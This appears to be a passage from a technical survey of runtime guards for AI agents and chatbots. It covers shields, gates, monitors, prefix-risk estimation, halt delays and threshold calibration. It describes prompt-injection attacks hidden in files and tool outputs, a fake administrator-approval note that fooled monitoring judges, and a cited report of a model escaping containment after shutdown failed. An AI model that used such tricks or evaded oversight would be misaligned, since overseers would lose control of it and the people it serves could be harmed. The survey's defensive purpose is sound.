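A provider can delay text much more easily than an agent's actions, because the model doesn't need the user's reaction to write its next sentence. The provider can wait until the model finishes a reply, then check the whole reply against any rule about it before showing the user any of the text. This check would catch the missing medical warning from the previous section, and the provider could add the warning before releasing the reply.

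Checking a full reply before showing it makes the user wait for the entire reply. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise, a smaller buffer that holds about one sentence. When the model finishes a sentence, a separate guard model checks it together with the user's request and everything written so far. Meanwhile, the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. The user sees a sentence only after the guard has passed it.

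Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying replies from their test set at different writing speeds. The average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused for every check, the reply would finish 576 milliseconds late (16 × 36). If the checks ran while the model kept writing, only the last one added a delay, as long as the model took longer to write a chunk than the guard took to check one. This was true at speeds up to 160 tokens per second, where a 10-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the guard fell slightly behind, and the total delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

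These figures measure when the reply finishes, but a user also notices when it starts. At 20 tokens per second, the average reply would appear as follows:

| Method | First text appears after | Reply complete after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0.05 s | 8.00 s |
| Hold the whole reply, then check | 8.04 s | 8.04 s |
| Check each sentence while the model pauses | 0.54 s | 8.58 s |
| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | 0.54 s | 8.04 s |

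Holding back each sentence until it is complete delays the start of the reply by half a second and lets the guard judge whole sentences instead of fragments. But like an executed payment, a released sentence can't be taken back. If the danger becomes clear only in the sixth sentence, the user may already have read five. A sentence buffer also doesn't help the guard discover any sooner that the medical warning is missing. The provider can still add the warning at the end of the reply, which satisfies a rule that requires it somewhere in the reply but not one that requires it before the advice.

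### A gate in front or a monitor alongside

SentGuard runs its guard in parallel with the model but acts as a gate, holding the text until the guard has checked it. An agent's actions are harder to check in parallel because the next step often depends on the result of the action under review. A gate that takes one second per call therefore adds almost a second to each step, so a run with a call every five seconds takes about 20% longer.

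A monitor that runs alongside the agent adds no such delay, and it can spend longer analyzing the whole history of the run. But the agent keeps working during that analysis, while someone decides what to do, and until the order to stop takes effect.

Model output in OpenAI's research systems stops within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). An agent that makes one call every five seconds can complete seven calls in that time (35 ÷ 5), and the lender's entire run has seven steps. At that pace, a halt order issued right after step 1 could take effect only after the assistant had sent both payments, leaked the file and reported that it was finished.

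OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so the total delay also includes the time needed to notice the problem and decide. If the total delay is d seconds and the agent makes a call every c seconds, roughly d/c calls go through. If a monitor needed 25 seconds to raise the alarm and get a decision, the total would be 60 seconds, or 12 calls at one every 5 seconds.

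*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI stops flagged jobs. When a monitor flags a job, it sends the job's identifier to a central system, which can revoke the job's permission. The software that runs the model checks that permission when the job next requests output, and refuses the request if it has been revoked. The refusal can be delayed by a cache, a stored copy of earlier permissions that can be out of date. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and wants the stop to be immediate. Even an immediate refusal would only prevent new output, and wouldn't by itself cancel a bank transfer already under way.

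An attempt to stop a run can also fail altogether. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes a run in which an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, which is enough time for 1,800 calls at one call every five seconds.

If a monitor running alongside an agent crashes, the agent normally continues unmonitored. A gate that fails can instead block everything until it works again, and OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output in the same way if the system goes down. With this design, a fault in the safeguard also stops harmless work.

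A deployer can use both a gate and a slower monitor, gating only the actions that are hard to undo. The lender could gate only transfers and outgoing email. Five of the seven steps in the day's run would then have to wait for a check.

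## When must a guard act before the last step?

A gate that blocks only the action that would complete a violation can act too late, even if it makes no errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake before it has broken any rule. The paper's remedy is a shield, a gate that a program computes in advance from a rule and a model of the environment. It blocks any action that could leave the agent with no safe way to continue.

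Alshiekh and colleagues built shields for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The same calculation applies to any agent whose actions have delayed consequences.

### A car and a cliff

Suppose a car's position runs from 0 to 5, and position 5 is over the cliff. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the driver keeps the speed or changes it by 1, and the car then moves forward by the new speed.

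At position 4 and speed 2, the car is still on solid ground. But the driver can only slow to speed 1, which takes the car to position 5, so every available action leads over the cliff. The last chance to prevent this was at position 2, where the driver chose speed 2 and the car moved to position 4. A gate that only checks whether the next position is over the cliff would have allowed that move.

These are the new speeds that a shield allows:

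| Position | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | None |

The shield differs from the one-step gate only at position 2, where it forbids speed 2. With the shield on, a car never reaches position 4 at speed 2 unless it starts in that state.

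A guard must intervene much earlier when a car is moving faster. A car that brakes as hard as possible from speed v still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 positions, which is 1 position from speed 2 and 45 from speed 10.

### Computing the winning region

To compute a shield, a program first turns the rule into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace and enters an error state when the trace so far is a bad prefix. It then combines the automaton with a model of the environment, so that each combined state records both the automaton's state and the agent's situation. These combined states form a game in which the agent picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state.

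The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The program finds it by repeatedly removing states:

- W₀ is the set of all states in which the rule is still unbroken.
- Wₖ₊₁ contains each state in Wₖ that has at least one action whose every possible outcome is also in Wₖ.
- The program stops when a round removes nothing.

For the car, W₀ has 15 states (five positions times three speeds). The first round removes position 4 at speed 2. The second round removes nothing, because a car at position 3 and speed 2 can slow to 1 and then stop at position 4. The winning region therefore has 14 states, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are guaranteed to keep the car inside it.

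The calculation always ends, because each round except the last removes at least one of finitely many states. It also finds the largest possible region, because if the agent can stay inside some set of unbroken states forever, every state in that set has an action that keeps the agent in the set, so no round can remove any of them.

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Now suppose the road is icy, and a moving car may slide one extra position at any step. The first round then also removes position 3 at speed 2, because the car could slide to position 5 even if it slows to speed 1. Even from position 0, choosing speed 2 could now take the car to position 3 at speed 2, which is outside the region. The shield therefore blocks speed 2 at every position, even if slides are rare.

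Some rules require a guard to keep track of past actions as well as look ahead. In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a water tank. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 liters, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters a second, and there may be no outflow. If the controller opened the valve at 94 liters, the tank could reach 100 before the valve was allowed to close, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. This game has 602 states because it tracks both the water level and the recent valve settings.

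Sometimes the winning region is empty, and then no shield exists. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, which extends shields from yes-or-no facts to rules about numbers. This would happen if the lender required the assistant to pay every invoice on the day it arrives. Kestrel can send invoices for $1,100 in one day, as it did, and the assistant must then break either the new rule or Rule B. The lender would have to change one of the rules or persuade Kestrel to accept a daily limit.

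### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, so it also works with an agent that is already trained. If the agent submits a ranked list of actions, the shield executes the first safe one and picks an action itself only if the whole list is unsafe.

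Researchers tested shields in four simulated settings. In a driving task, an unshielded learner was still hitting walls at the end of the simulation, while a shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the learner's performance. In a water-tank task, learners found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions without hitting walls, and only the unshielded learners ever received penalties that outweighed their rewards.

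Computing the shields for the grids, the car and the tank took at most about two seconds each, but the models were small. The car's shield, for instance, took into account only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield also has to stay on after training, because the agent may not have learned to avoid the actions the shield kept replacing.

Sometimes the unsafe choice is to do nothing. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) describes shields with clocks. In one example, a light switch must blink at least once every 3 time units while the light is off. If 3 units pass without a blink, any further delay breaks the rule, so the shield produces the blink itself, which the paper calls a last-chance action. Some of the shields also guarantee to hand control back within a fixed time. A shield like this could enforce a one-hour limit on receipts by sending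 the receipt just before the hour is up, which an ordinary gate can't do.

### Shields that use probabilities

A worst-case shield treats a slide that happens once a year like one that happens every minute. Probabilistic shields take the odds into account, so their models must give a probability for each outcome of each action. The lowest achievable risk r of a violation is 1 in states where the rule is already broken. For other states s and actions a:

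- r(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′), summed over the possible next states s′
- r(s) = the smallest r(s, a) among the available actions

Suppose the car slides in 1% of the steps in which it moves. If the driver chooses speed 2 at position 0, the car goes over the cliff only if it slides on that step and slides again while braking at position 3, so the risk is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The same choice has a risk of about 2% at position 1 and always sends the car over the cliff at position 2. A shield with a risk limit of 1% would allow speed 2 at position 0, which the worst-case shield forbids.

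A fixed limit on risk can block every action when all of them are risky. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, therefore compare each action's risk with that of the safest available action, which is always allowed, however dangerous it is.

They also address the computation needed to build a shield in advance, which grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the situation and the actions. Their online shield calculates risks during the run, and only for decisions the agent may soon face. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until the next junction, so the shield can work out the risks there while the robot travels. They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, whose state space is too large to analyze easily in advance.

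The online shield needs a probability model of how the other players or robots move, which its designers must write or learn from observations. It also calculates only a limited number of steps ahead. A car at speed 10 with 40 positions of solid ground left goes over the cliff on the seventh step even if it brakes at full force, so a five-step calculation would miss the danger.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that lets users judge risk by probability or by the worst case. Users supply a model, a safety property and a risk limit. To consider the worst case, they can replace random outcomes with an opponent's choices.

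### When a language agent needs lookahead

If doing nothing is always possible and always safe, an agent's guard doesn't need to look beyond the immediate outcomes of each proposed action. Every state where the rule is unbroken then has a safe action, so the first round of the calculation removes nothing and the winning region contains all of those states. In Ray's theorem, nothing happens unless the gate allows it, so the gate can enforce any safety property one action at a time.

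Rules A and B are like this, since an assistant that stops working can't leak a file or exceed the cap. But the gate has to account for every possible immediate outcome. If the bank's software might execute a $600 transfer twice after a lost connection, the gate has to count it as $1,200.

A one-step gate fails when a half-finished task is itself harmful. Suppose the assistant moves a customer's savings to a new account in two calls, a withdrawal and a deposit, and the lender requires every run to end with the money in one account or the other. The deposit is possible only if the new account passes an identity check. If the assistant withdraws the money and the check then fails, it can't finish the transfer, and stopping breaks the lender's rule. This state is equivalent to position 4 at speed 2. A shield would block the withdrawal until the new account had passed the check.

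The result changes if the assistant can always put the money back into the old account. The state after a failed check is then back in the winning region, so the shield can allow the withdrawal at any time, as long as it doesn't let the run end before the money is in one of the accounts.

### Checking the order of tool calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's tool calls. Under one rule, a shop's customer-service agent must identify the user before looking up an order, and the order must belong to that user. Other rules can require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it.

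Agent-C checks each tool call during generation, once the model has written the tool's name and arguments. It turns the rules, the earlier calls and the proposed call into a logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true, then searches for a continuation that satisfies the rules. If it finds one, Agent-C allows the call. If not, Agent-C discards the call's tokens and has the model write another. With commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities, Agent-C has to prompt the model again from the beginning.

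Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Here are two of the models they used on the 115 retail tasks:

| Model | Runs that followed the policy, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the policy, without → with Agent-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% → 100% | 26% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% → 100% | 77% → 80% |

In 17 further retail tasks, the user pursued a forbidden goal, such as a refund to the wrong payment account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

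Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules, and Kamath and colleagues wrote those rules from the same policy, so the perfect scores for following the policy are not very surprising. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative. With Qwen3-32B, the protection increased the average task time from 333 to 480 seconds.

Agent-C allows a call if at least one compliant continuation exists, which is weaker than requiring that the agent be able to comply whatever happens. In the example of the customer's savings, suppose one rule requires a deposit after each withdrawal and another requires a successful identity check before any deposit. Agent-C would allow the withdrawal, since a successful check and a deposit could still follow. If the check then failed, Agent-C would block the deposit, and the money could not be deposited. It would mark the end of the run as an error, and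 the guarantee that Kamath and colleagues prove for complete runs excludes runs marked this way. A developer could prevent this by requiring the check before the withdrawal, but would first have to notice the problem.

Software can find some of these problems by solving a game between the agent and its tools. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a company manual into temporal logic, then builds the game. In the paper's example, an agent that books business travel must check the distance before booking and may not book a flight for trips under 500 kilometers. At each point, MENTOR marks the calls that break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and those that advance an unfinished duty.

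MENTOR also rejects the agent's "done" call while the trip is unbooked. When it blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests what to do next, which keeps the agent from repeating the blocked call. But if the booking site refuses every request, no guard can guarantee a booking, and MENTOR lets the agent stop after a preset number of calls.

Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed successfully in all five attempts. On one set of office tasks, the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 51% without a guard and 72% with MENTOR. It scored 62% with AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, and 28% with DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. MENTOR's benefit was smaller on a set of retail tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 23% to 26%, a difference well within the margin of error.

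### Learning the model from past runs

A developer who has no manual to translate can try to learn a model from logs. But logs of well-behaved agents contain few disasters, and a model that uses the logged frequencies as its probabilities gives any disaster missing from the logs a probability of zero.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, demonstrate this in a simulated file system. They describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and estimate from 4,000 logged runs how each type of call changes those facts. A shield that relied on the raw frequencies certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent caused harm every time.

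Their own shield instead allows for estimation error. If a call has too few records, the shield assumes the worst of the outcomes that an engineer has listed as possible. It blocked only 4.2% of the combinations of situation and call. Seven agents, six of them using language models, caused no harm in 1,050 runs behind the shield. In some runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, this attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B in 31 of 39 runs.

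The same shield works for different agents because it models how the environment responds to each call, whichever agent makes it. But Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always safe, so their guarantee wouldn't cover an assistant that stopped after withdrawing the customer's savings.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption in its main example, where a household robot turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a package. The robot must not stay away for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Stopping it on the porch would make things worse, so the guard has to bring it back in time, switch off the stove remotely or ask a person for help.

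ProbGuard, which is unrelated to a monitor for streamed text of the same name, learns a Markov chain from past runs. This is a table of how often one situation follows another, assuming that only the current situation matters. From the table it calculates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

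| Intervention | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at the 0.9 threshold was safer and more productive than stopping it at 0.5. Only the strictest stopping rule nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the useful work.

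In a driving simulator, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before the violation, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so that figure is weak evidence of how early it can recognize danger.

ProbGuard estimates how likely a particular driver is to stay safe, while the winning region contains the states from which staying safe is still possible. A car at position 3 and speed 2 on a dry road is inside the region because its driver can still brake in time. If this driver braked in time in only half of such cases in the logs, the learned chain gives a 50% chance of staying safe. The forecast is useful for this driver, but forecasting for a new driver, or a new version of an AI model, would require new logs.

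### Modeling an open environment

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model, which they consider unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation. The model has to include everything the environment might do. Unrealistic possibilities make the shield too strict, as they might on the icy road, and missing ones make it unsafe. Their construction counts the game as won once the environment does something the model rules out. The shield therefore stops restricting the agent when the model has proved wrong, whereas a deployer would probably prefer it to raise an alarm.

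A water tank has only a level and a valve, but the lender's assistant deals with a bank, a loan system, colleagues who use the same accounts, and everyone who can send it an email. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the tools' data while Agent-C is working. In a real office, a colleague might pay Kestrel $400 by hand just after Agent-C reads the day's total. The assistant's next transfer could then pass the check and still break Rule B.

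MENTOR can also make errors when reading text, because it uses a language model to turn task descriptions and tool results into facts that its game can track. If the model labels a 450-kilometer trip as over 500 kilometers, MENTOR will allow a forbidden flight. The rules translated from the manual can also be wrong, and Anand and colleagues found that weaker models produced noticeably worse ones.

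Logs can reveal some missing facts. Baheri and Wei tested whether earlier events still helped predict the next situation once the current one was known. If so, their list of facts was incomplete. When they removed the fact that the agent had received confirmation, the test detected a problem in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data. They point out that such a test can't prove a list is complete. Wang and colleagues had only 30 runs per scenario, whereas a formal guarantee for their household models would have required between 530 and about 100,000.

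Changing the tools may be easier than modeling the environment well. If the bank offered a single call that either moved the savings into the new account or did nothing, the money could never get stuck between accounts. The assistant could then stop at any point, and the lender would need only a one-step gate.

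## How should a monitor act when it can only estimate the risk?

Guaranteed gates and shields need an exact rule and, if they look ahead, a model of the environment. For most of what a chatbot can write, developers have neither. Their monitors instead score each prefix by how dangerous it looks, and someone has to choose the score at which to stop a run. The ideal score is the exact prefix risk, but even with that score, early detection has some limits.

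### From verdicts to probabilities

For a prefix u, the prefix risk is a conditional probability:

R(u) = P(the run ends in harm | the run begins with u)

For text, the model's own token probabilities determine the risk. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats a language model as a Markov chain that adds one token at a time. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, and the risk of a prompt is the total probability of all harmful replies up to a given length. Two models can both refuse a prompt in a test and still differ greatly in risk, because the test shows only one reply from each. Prefix risk is the same sum over the harmful continuations of a partial reply.

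A bad prefix has risk 1, since every continuation violates the rule, and a good prefix has risk 0. For any other prefix, the three-valued verdict is "?", no matter how likely a violation is. If the medical chatbot has given no warning by token 470, the risk that the warning will be missing is already close to 1. A monitor that uses risk can therefore act long before a bad prefix exists.

### Exact risk is a martingale

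Suppose the lender's assistant has just read the two Kestrel invoices, and the risk that it will exceed the daily cap is 20%. There is a 75% chance that it next schedules the smaller invoice for tomorrow, which lowers the risk to 4%. Otherwise it does something that raises the risk to 68%. The average of the two new risks, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 68% = 20%, the same as before.

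This holds for every prefix, by the law of total probability:

R(u) = Σ P(a | u) · R(ua), summed over the possible next steps a

The risk is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A monitor that expects the risk to be higher after the next step has therefore underestimated it now. In *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026) use the same framework to predict wrong answers. They prove that an early estimate loses little accuracy if the remaining tokens, however many there are, are unlikely to change it much.

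Two guarantees follow for a monitor that knows the exact risk and stops a run as soon as it reaches 0.8:

- At least 80% of the stopped runs would have ended in harm. Each had a risk of at least 0.8 when it stopped, so the average is at least 0.8 too. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves the same fact about replies selected at a stopping point that depends on the reply.
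- If the initial risk is 2%, the monitor stops at most 2.5% of runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 200 would end in harm. Harmful runs must make up at least 80% of those stopped, so the monitor can stop at most 200 / 0.8 = 250.

Neither guarantee concerns timing. Here are invented figures for two agents that both start with a 2% risk and, in these runs, both cause harm at step 4:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
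| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk builds up | 2% | 10% | 35% | 85% | 100% |
| Risk jumps | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% |

The monitor stops the first agent one step before the harm. It can't stop the second agent early, because nothing in that agent's first three steps changes the risk of harm. Early detection is possible only when the risk rises before the harm occurs. A gate that checks each action before it runs could still block the second agent's fourth step, but if the output were text that the user sees immediately, the monitor would detect the harm too late.

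*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a method for finding such jumps. The method samples continuations at each token of a reply, records how they end, and looks for "forking tokens", whose replacement would lead to a very different outcome. *Forking Fast* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions and finds that, with many samples, the distribution of final answers is stable almost everywhere but changes abruptly at a few points, sometimes after a single token. If harmful replies behave the same way, the warning time depends on where the fork is. A fork where the model commits to helping could come well before the harm, while a fork at the harmful token gives no warning.

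### Estimating risk from sampled continuations

A developer can estimate the risk of a prefix by sampling some of the possible replies, since nobody can add up the probabilities of all of them. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this for ProbGuard, a text monitor. They have the model write 16 separate continuations of each prefix, each up to 512 tokens long, and a judge model labels each complete reply safe or unsafe. The estimated risk is the share of replies labeled unsafe.

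With N sampled continuations and a true risk r, the standard error of the estimated risk is √(r(1 − r)/N). For 16 samples, it is largest at r = 0.5, where it equals 0.125, and halving it takes four times as many samples. Small risks are even harder to measure. If the true risk is 2%, all 16 continuations are safe 72% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 1/16, or about 6%.

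Random error also undermines the guarantee for stopping at 0.8. Suppose the true risk stays at 60% for 20 checks, each with 16 new samples. Each estimate has only a 6.5% chance of reaching 0.8, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 74%. The monitor would stop most of these runs, and only 60% of those it stopped would have ended in harm.

Generating 16 continuations at every check would also be slow and use a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues use the estimates to train a smaller predictor. Its inputs are the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step so far. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) also train their monitor, StreamGuard, on sampled continuations.

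Huang and colleagues measured the predictor's accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between its prediction and the sampled estimate. On one set of prompts, the predictor scored 0.014 and the best existing monitor scored 0.115. The predictor's remaining error may be mostly noise in the estimates, because even a perfect predictor would score 0.0156 (0.125²) on prefixes with a risk of 50%. The comparison also depends on the judge model, since the estimate is too low when the judge labels a harmful reply safe.

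An agent's continuations are harder to sample because running them would send real emails and move real money. To sample them safely, a developer needs a simulated office or a table of transitions learned from past runs, like the one Wang and colleagues used for their household robot.

### Rare harms and repeated checks

A monitor that checks each reply 100 times, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, stops 9.5% of harmless replies if its errors are independent. The real figure is probably lower, because neighboring prefixes are nearly identical and errors on them tend to coincide.

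Harm is also rare in most deployments. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and stops 0.1% of harmless ones, with both rates measured per run. In a million runs, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also stops about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct (90 / 1,090). In a test set where half the runs are harmful, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

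Risk scores must also be corrected for how rare harmful runs are. If a developer calibrates a monitor on a balanced test set, a score of 0.8 means that the evidence is four times as probable in a harmful run as in a harmless one. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, that evidence only raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.04%. For the risk to reach 80%, the evidence would have to be about 40,000 times as probable in a harmful run as in a harmless one.

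Even an alarm that is right 8% of the time can justify stopping a run. Ray gives a rule that, when blocking doesn't affect later steps, amounts to blocking an action if

λp ≥ w(1 − p),

where p is the probability of a violation, λ is the cost of letting one through, and w is the cost of blocking a harmless action. If leaking a customer's file is 99 times as bad as delaying a harmless email, the lender should block any email with at least a 1% risk.

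An alarm can also trigger a second check by a slower, more accurate model instead of a stop. Such a model could easily review 1,090 runs out of a million. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) uses this approach to detect AI-generated video. Passing the 15% of clips that were hardest to classify to a larger model raised accuracy from 75% to 78%, with a seventh of the computation needed to run the larger model on every clip.

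### One threshold for the whole run

To limit false alarms over whole runs, a developer can record the highest risk score in each of a set of harmless runs and choose a threshold that only 1% of these scores reach. A run triggers an alarm only if its highest score reaches the threshold, so checking more often doesn't push the false alarm rate above 1%. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove this, and also prove that using a separate threshold for each prefix length, with a 1% error rate at each, can cause false alarms in more than 1% of harmless runs. In their tests on videos, the single threshold kept the false alarm rate on target only when new videos resembled those used to set it.

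*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) corrects for sample size. If k of n harmless runs trigger an alarm, it requires (k + 1)/(n + 1) to be no higher than the target false-alarm rate. With a target of 1%, 999 runs allow nine false alarms, and certifying any threshold takes at least 99 runs. The method can limit misses instead, but this leads to more false alarms.

It can't improve the underlying scores, though. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful replies in one dataset using scores from a model trained to recognize harmful tokens. They caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in a set of longer conversations, where they used a general safety classifier.

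A fixed threshold uses only the most alarming score, while a sequential test combines all the scores so far. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built such a test to predict when an agent's final answer will be wrong. It calculates

M = P(scores so far | failing run) / P(scores so far | successful run).

In successful runs, M starts at 1 and is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, which also gives the 2.5% limit above, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

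M is also related to prefix risk, because the current odds of failure are the initial odds multiplied by M. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, M = 20 corresponds to a risk of only 0.2%. So although the test limits how many harmless runs it stops, most of its alarms could still be wrong.

In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues have to learn M from a few hundred past runs, and errors in the learned ratio can break the guarantee. They therefore set the threshold from the highest value of M in each successful past run. These are their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%:

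| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Learned M, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Learned M, threshold from past runs | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores, threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |

A limit of 40% would be far too high for most deployments. To guarantee a limit of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the procedure needs at least 2,995 successful runs, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

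Sadhuka and colleagues found that their test also stopped failing runs sooner than a threshold on raw scores did. Schirmer and colleagues, however, found that simple thresholds gave earlier alarms on mathematics problems. But they averaged the delay only over the failing runs that each monitor flagged, so a monitor that catches additional runs late looks slower.

### Misses against false alarms

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to find the best trade-off a gate can achieve on a single action between missing violations and blocking compliant actions. The gate calculates how many times more probable the available information would be if the action were a violation than if it were compliant, and it blocks the proposals with the highest ratios. For any permitted miss rate, this rule blocks the fewest compliant actions. Combining several judges doesn't improve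 the trade-off if they add no information.

Knowing who gave the instruction can help a monitor estimate risk. Ray built 123 pairs with identical tool calls and instructions, except that the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders, in the other. A judge that sees only the call can't do better than 50% at identifying the unauthorized version. When Ray included the source, a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorized version as riskier in 56% of pairs, counting ties as half, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 97%.

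To keep the probability of an unsafe run below δ over H steps, Ray limits the miss rate at each step to δ/H. Ray sets the threshold from the scores of n known violations using conformal calibration, which needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the k-th lowest violation, where k is (n + 1)δ/H rounded down. If k is 0, the gate blocks every action. With δ = 10% and H = 20, this happens when there are fewer than 199 known violations. Calibrating on whole runs removes the division by H and lowers the minimum to nine runs, but those runs must be representative of complete future runs.

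Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and half of those were too few to calibrate a gate to miss at most 5% of violations, so every gate blocked every instruction. With the limit raised to 10%, a gate using Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

Conformal calibration also assumes that future violations resemble the calibration examples, but an attacker can make them differ. Ray added a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the note raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

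### When blocking changes the agent's behavior

Ray proves that a developer can't, in general, choose a threshold by replaying recorded runs and counting the actions that a gate would have blocked. The runs were recorded without a gate, so they don't show what the agent does after a block.

The proof compares two agents, A and B, that each make two proposals, all with the same risk score. Suppose each agent's first proposal is a violation half the time. If the gate allows it, both agents then propose something harmless. If the gate blocks it, A proposes something harmless, but B proposes a violation half the time. Recordings made without a gate therefore look the same for both agents. To prevent every violation, a gate has to block both agents' first proposals and B's second. On average, it blocks 0.5 harmless actions per run with A and 1 with B.

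The rule for weighing costs needs an extra term in this case:

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Γ is the expected loss over the rest of the run if the monitor blocks the action, minus the expected loss if it allows it. It is positive if a block is likely to provoke another attempt. A gate can also benefit from keeping a record of what it has blocked. In a small model of an agent that retries, with a 5% limit on unsafe runs, the best gate with a full memory blocked 0.551 harmless proposals per run, compared with 1.137 for the best fixed-threshold gate.

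Ray also ran a real agent with a gate in place, using the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 949 AgentDojo episodes in which tool outputs contained malicious instructions:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

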